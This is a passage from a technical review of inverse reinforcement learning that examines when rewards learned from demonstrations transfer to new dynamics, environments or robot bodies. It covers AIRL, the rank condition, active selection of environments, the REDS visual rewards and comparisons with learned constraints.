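The cart example shows why the extra condition matters. Adding a bonus of 5 for each step at the door does not affect the robot's choice in the source, because it spends exactly one step there whichever button it presses. But if the target lets the robot wait at the door, waiting forever is worth 50 and going to the sink only 14, so it never leaves. This reward is state-only and fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it fails to transfer because the robot can never return to the door in the source, so we cannot infer from its behaviour what being there is worth.

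Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two experiments. In the first, a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal, and they then moved the wall. In the second, a four-legged robot had to walk to the right after they had disabled and shortened its two front legs. In both, they trained a new policy on the learned reward. They report that state-only rewards led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. AIRL had done only about as well as the imitation method GAIL in the source settings, so here too source performance did not predict transfer.

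Later results were less consistent. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which AIRL transferred poorly in some settings. Those studies attributed the poor transfer to the decomposability condition, which they considered unrealistic, or to gaps in the proof that AIRL recovers the reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead attribute it to the reinforcement learning algorithm used. They recommend inferring the reward with PPO, which learns only from its current policy's behaviour, and training on that reward in the target environment with SAC, which reuses old experience. They report that this combination significantly improved transfer.

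Their theoretical argument is weaker. It replaces decomposability with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, which requires the demonstrator to end up in the same part of the environment wherever it starts. They show that a random matrix almost certainly meets this condition when there are many states. But such a matrix lets a robot jump from any state to any other, whereas real robots move to nearby states. The condition also can't be sufficient. If the cart always rolled on from the window to the sink, the example would satisfy the condition, but the bonus at the door would still go unnoticed.

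A state-only reward also can't represent a preference about actions, such as using little force, unless the designer adds the relevant quantity to the state. Restricting a reward to the state, like restricting a constraint's inputs to position, relies on the designer to choose suitable inputs.

### Demonstrators in different environments

A second demonstrator can resolve much of the ambiguity without this restriction. In a kitchen with the wires swapped, someone with the same true reward presses right. The reward for pressing left then explains the behavior in only one kitchen, so the learner can reject it.

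Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that can be added to the reward without changing the demonstrations. Demonstrations from two environments with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the only such change common to both environments is adding the same number everywhere. This requirement is called the *rank condition*, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit the general result to Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022). The two kitchens don't meet the rank condition, because the bonus at the door goes undetected in both. Demonstrations in a third kitchen, where the robot can wait at the door, would reveal the bonus.

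The result assumes that the learner knows the demonstrators' exact action probabilities, and that the demonstrators choose somewhat randomly, with better actions more likely. The learner can then use how often they make mistakes to infer how much better one action is than another. This would also let it infer the size of a penalty, whereas a perfect demonstrator's behavior shows only that the penalty is large enough to deter it. But these mistakes can be rare. In the cart example, with a standard randomness bonus of weight 1, the demonstrator presses the wrong button about once in 8,100 runs.

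Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learned reward can transfer badly even when the rank condition holds, if the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, one of two states gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment, and one action has a very slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds, but both demonstrators behave almost randomly, so the opposite of the true reward explains their behavior nearly as well as the true one. In a new environment where actions do control the next state, a robot that uses the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in total reward, when a lifetime in the good state gives 10.

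The two environments therefore have to differ enough, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference as an angle $\theta$ between their sets of undetectable changes. (It is the second of the principal angles between the two sets, since the first is always zero.) If the learned reward explains both demonstrators to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss under any dynamics is at most

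$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes this bound 66 times larger. The constant $\sigma$ is also extremely small, as it is in the matching bound for constraints, so the theorem is better at showing which environments to choose than at certifying a particular reward.

Their experiment supports that use. Two demonstrators crossed a gridworld, one with wind from a fixed direction and the other with wind perpendicular to it. The probability that the wind pushed them off course ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, and each demonstrator gave between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then tested the learned reward in two new settings, one with wind from a new direction and one with no wind but with the four movement commands rearranged. Stronger wind during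 the demonstrations increased the angle and improved transfer to both settings.

### Choosing which environments to demonstrate in

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration. Their method first goes through each of the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for good behaviour.

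Their first transfer theorem covers the dynamics the learner can choose from. After the warm-up, the worst loss across these dynamics shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithms. This rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. A second theorem covers dynamics outside the set and adds an error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because the error comes from parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveals, such as the bonus at the door.

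The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten dynamics. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics, multiplied by 100. In the "even" training sets, every pair of dynamics differed to a similar degree, while in the "uneven" sets some dynamics resembled each other and others differed from the rest.

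| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Imitation designed to withstand changed dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Policy copied under one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned under one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The last two rows count against the original argument for learning rewards. A reward learned under a single set of dynamics transferred worse than a copied policy. Learning from all ten dynamics in turn cut the reward learner's loss by 83 per cent with the even sets. Active choice added little to that, but with the uneven sets it cut the loss by a further third.

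In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with three goals. When it chose actively without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations on mazes taken in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The simulated demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that all the other cells were worth the same. A person would probably stop instead, so this may not work with human demonstrators.

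The guarantees cover only the version with a warm-up, which did slightly worse. They also assume a finite number of states, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator whose degree of randomness is known.

Choosing questions with the target in mind can also help when people compare pairs of runs instead of giving demonstrations. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) ignore uncertainty about the reward that wouldn't affect how it ranks behaviour in the target. They report improvements of up to 85 per cent over the standard way of choosing questions, which aims to estimate every parameter of the reward.

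### Using data from the target

An engineer may also have recordings of how the target responds to actions, but no demonstrations there. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such recordings while inferring the reward. The usual approach estimates the reward in the source, freezes it, and then plans in the target, so any error in the reward carries over into the plan. Their method estimates the reward and plans together, which removes the main effect of failing to fit the source equations exactly. Errors from having too little source data to estimate the dynamics remain.

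They tested it in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, its discount factor and how much randomness the policy should have. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the results at three randomness settings were:

| Randomness setting | Error in state values, two stages | Error in state values, joint | Regret, two stages | Regret, joint |
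|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method predicted patients' outcomes much more accurately, but it hardly changed the treatments. Regret, the value lost by not treating optimally, fell by only 1 to 4 per cent. If transfer means producing the right behaviour, the May 2026 method is a small improvement.

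It also avoids the ambiguity problem without solving it. Hao and colleagues fix the reward of one reference action (giving no treatment) in every state. If that choice is wrong, the transferred reward may also be wrong, no matter how much data the learner has.

### From a Panda arm to a Sawyer arm

The methods described so far need the source and target to have the same states, which rules out most changes to the agent's body. A reward computed from images can avoid this restriction. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, which learns such a reward from videos of a task. People or programs label each frame with the current subtask, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door open. A network then learns to recognise the subtask from recent frames and to output a number that rises as the robot makes progress.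 The training objective compares these numbers with the subtask labels in a way that ignores differences due to shaping or scale.

The reward learned by Kim, Heo and colleagues takes no joint angles or motor commands as input, so it can score a robot that was not in its training data. In simulation, they trained it on videos of a Franka Panda arm taking an umbrella out of a stand, then used it to train a Sawyer arm on the same task. They present the result as a learning curve for this one task, and they expect such transfer to work for arms with similar numbers of joints. The experiment still tests transfer to a new robot more directly than the studies of learned formulas and reward machines do.

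REDS also transferred to new tasks. After training on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer, it provided rewards for closing a door and closing a window, with only the text instructions changed. Agents trained with these rewards learned the new tasks at least as well as agents whose rewards came from videos of those tasks.

REDS isn't clear evidence that scalar rewards transfer better than specifications, though. Its labels count completed subtasks, much as a reward machine's state records progress, and somebody has to define those subtasks. In a physical furniture-assembly task, 150 episodes of practice with REDS raised the average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45. With a reward based on video prediction and no subtasks, the average rose only from 1.10 to 1.25. But another method that used subtasks, with a person identifying them during training, did no better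 than the video-prediction reward, so subtask structure can't fully explain REDS's larger improvement. Kim, Heo and colleagues also expect REDS to have difficulty with large changes in background or camera angle, which would affect an image-based labelling function too.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) presents an earlier method that learns what several tasks have in common from a mixture of demonstrations without task labels, then infers the reward for a new but related task from a single demonstration. In tests where the dynamics changed after that demonstration but the goal stayed the same, the method did better than imitation and earlier reward-learning methods.

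Evidence from physical robots is harder to interpret. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up an object and place it on one side, then trained it to place the object on the other side. Starting from the first task's model, the arm reached 94 per cent success on the second task, compared with 53 per cent from scratch. These figures are for the best saved version of each model. The final versions succeeded 47 and 43 per cent of the time respectively, so most of the advantage depends on being able to test the saved versions and pick the best. The experiment also carried over the whole model, including its policy and its predictions of the dynamics, so it doesn't show what the reward contributed.

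### Were constraints compared with these methods?

The studies of learned constraints and task specifications mostly did not compare them with rewards learned for transfer. Anwar et al., Jang et al., Yue et al. and Lindner et al. mostly compared their methods with other constraint learners, corrections to a known reward, or rewards and penalties learned under one set of dynamics. The closest comparison to a reward learned for transfer is by Cho et al., who included Hier-AIRL, a hierarchical version of AIRL. None of these studies used demonstrators acting under different dynamics to identify the reward.

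This omission is understandable for the newer methods, because most of them work only in small environments with a finite number of states. But AIRL dates from 2017 and had already passed a transfer test on a disabled Ant when Anwar and colleagues transferred a learned wall constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs. Likewise, neither Fu and colleagues nor Villin and colleagues compared their rewards with a learned constraint.

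The two Ant results aren't directly comparable, because Anwar and colleagues gave each new robot its task reward, while AIRL had to learn from demonstrations that the Ant should walk to the right.

Giving the reward learner the constraint would not simply reverse this advantage, because the constraint can hide information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) showed this for a known constraint and an unknown reward. In their two-action example, the demonstrator can choose the better action at most three quarters of the time. Any difference in reward of 1.1 or more then leads to the same behaviour, so the learner can't tell a mild preference from an overwhelming one. The guarantees for learning from several environments assume that demonstrators have no such limits, which is doubtful for people who follow safety rules.

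The reward methods also focus on new dynamics, layouts and bodies, while the strongest argument for constraints concerns new goals. Even a correctly identified reward still includes the old goal. If the owner now wants the robot to set the table, somebody has to remove the reward for putting plates in the sink and keep the penalty for the rug. This should be easier with a state-only reward identified up to a constant, because the penalty stays attached to the rug. With an arbitrarily shaped reward, part of the penalty may have moved to the actions that used to lead to the rug.
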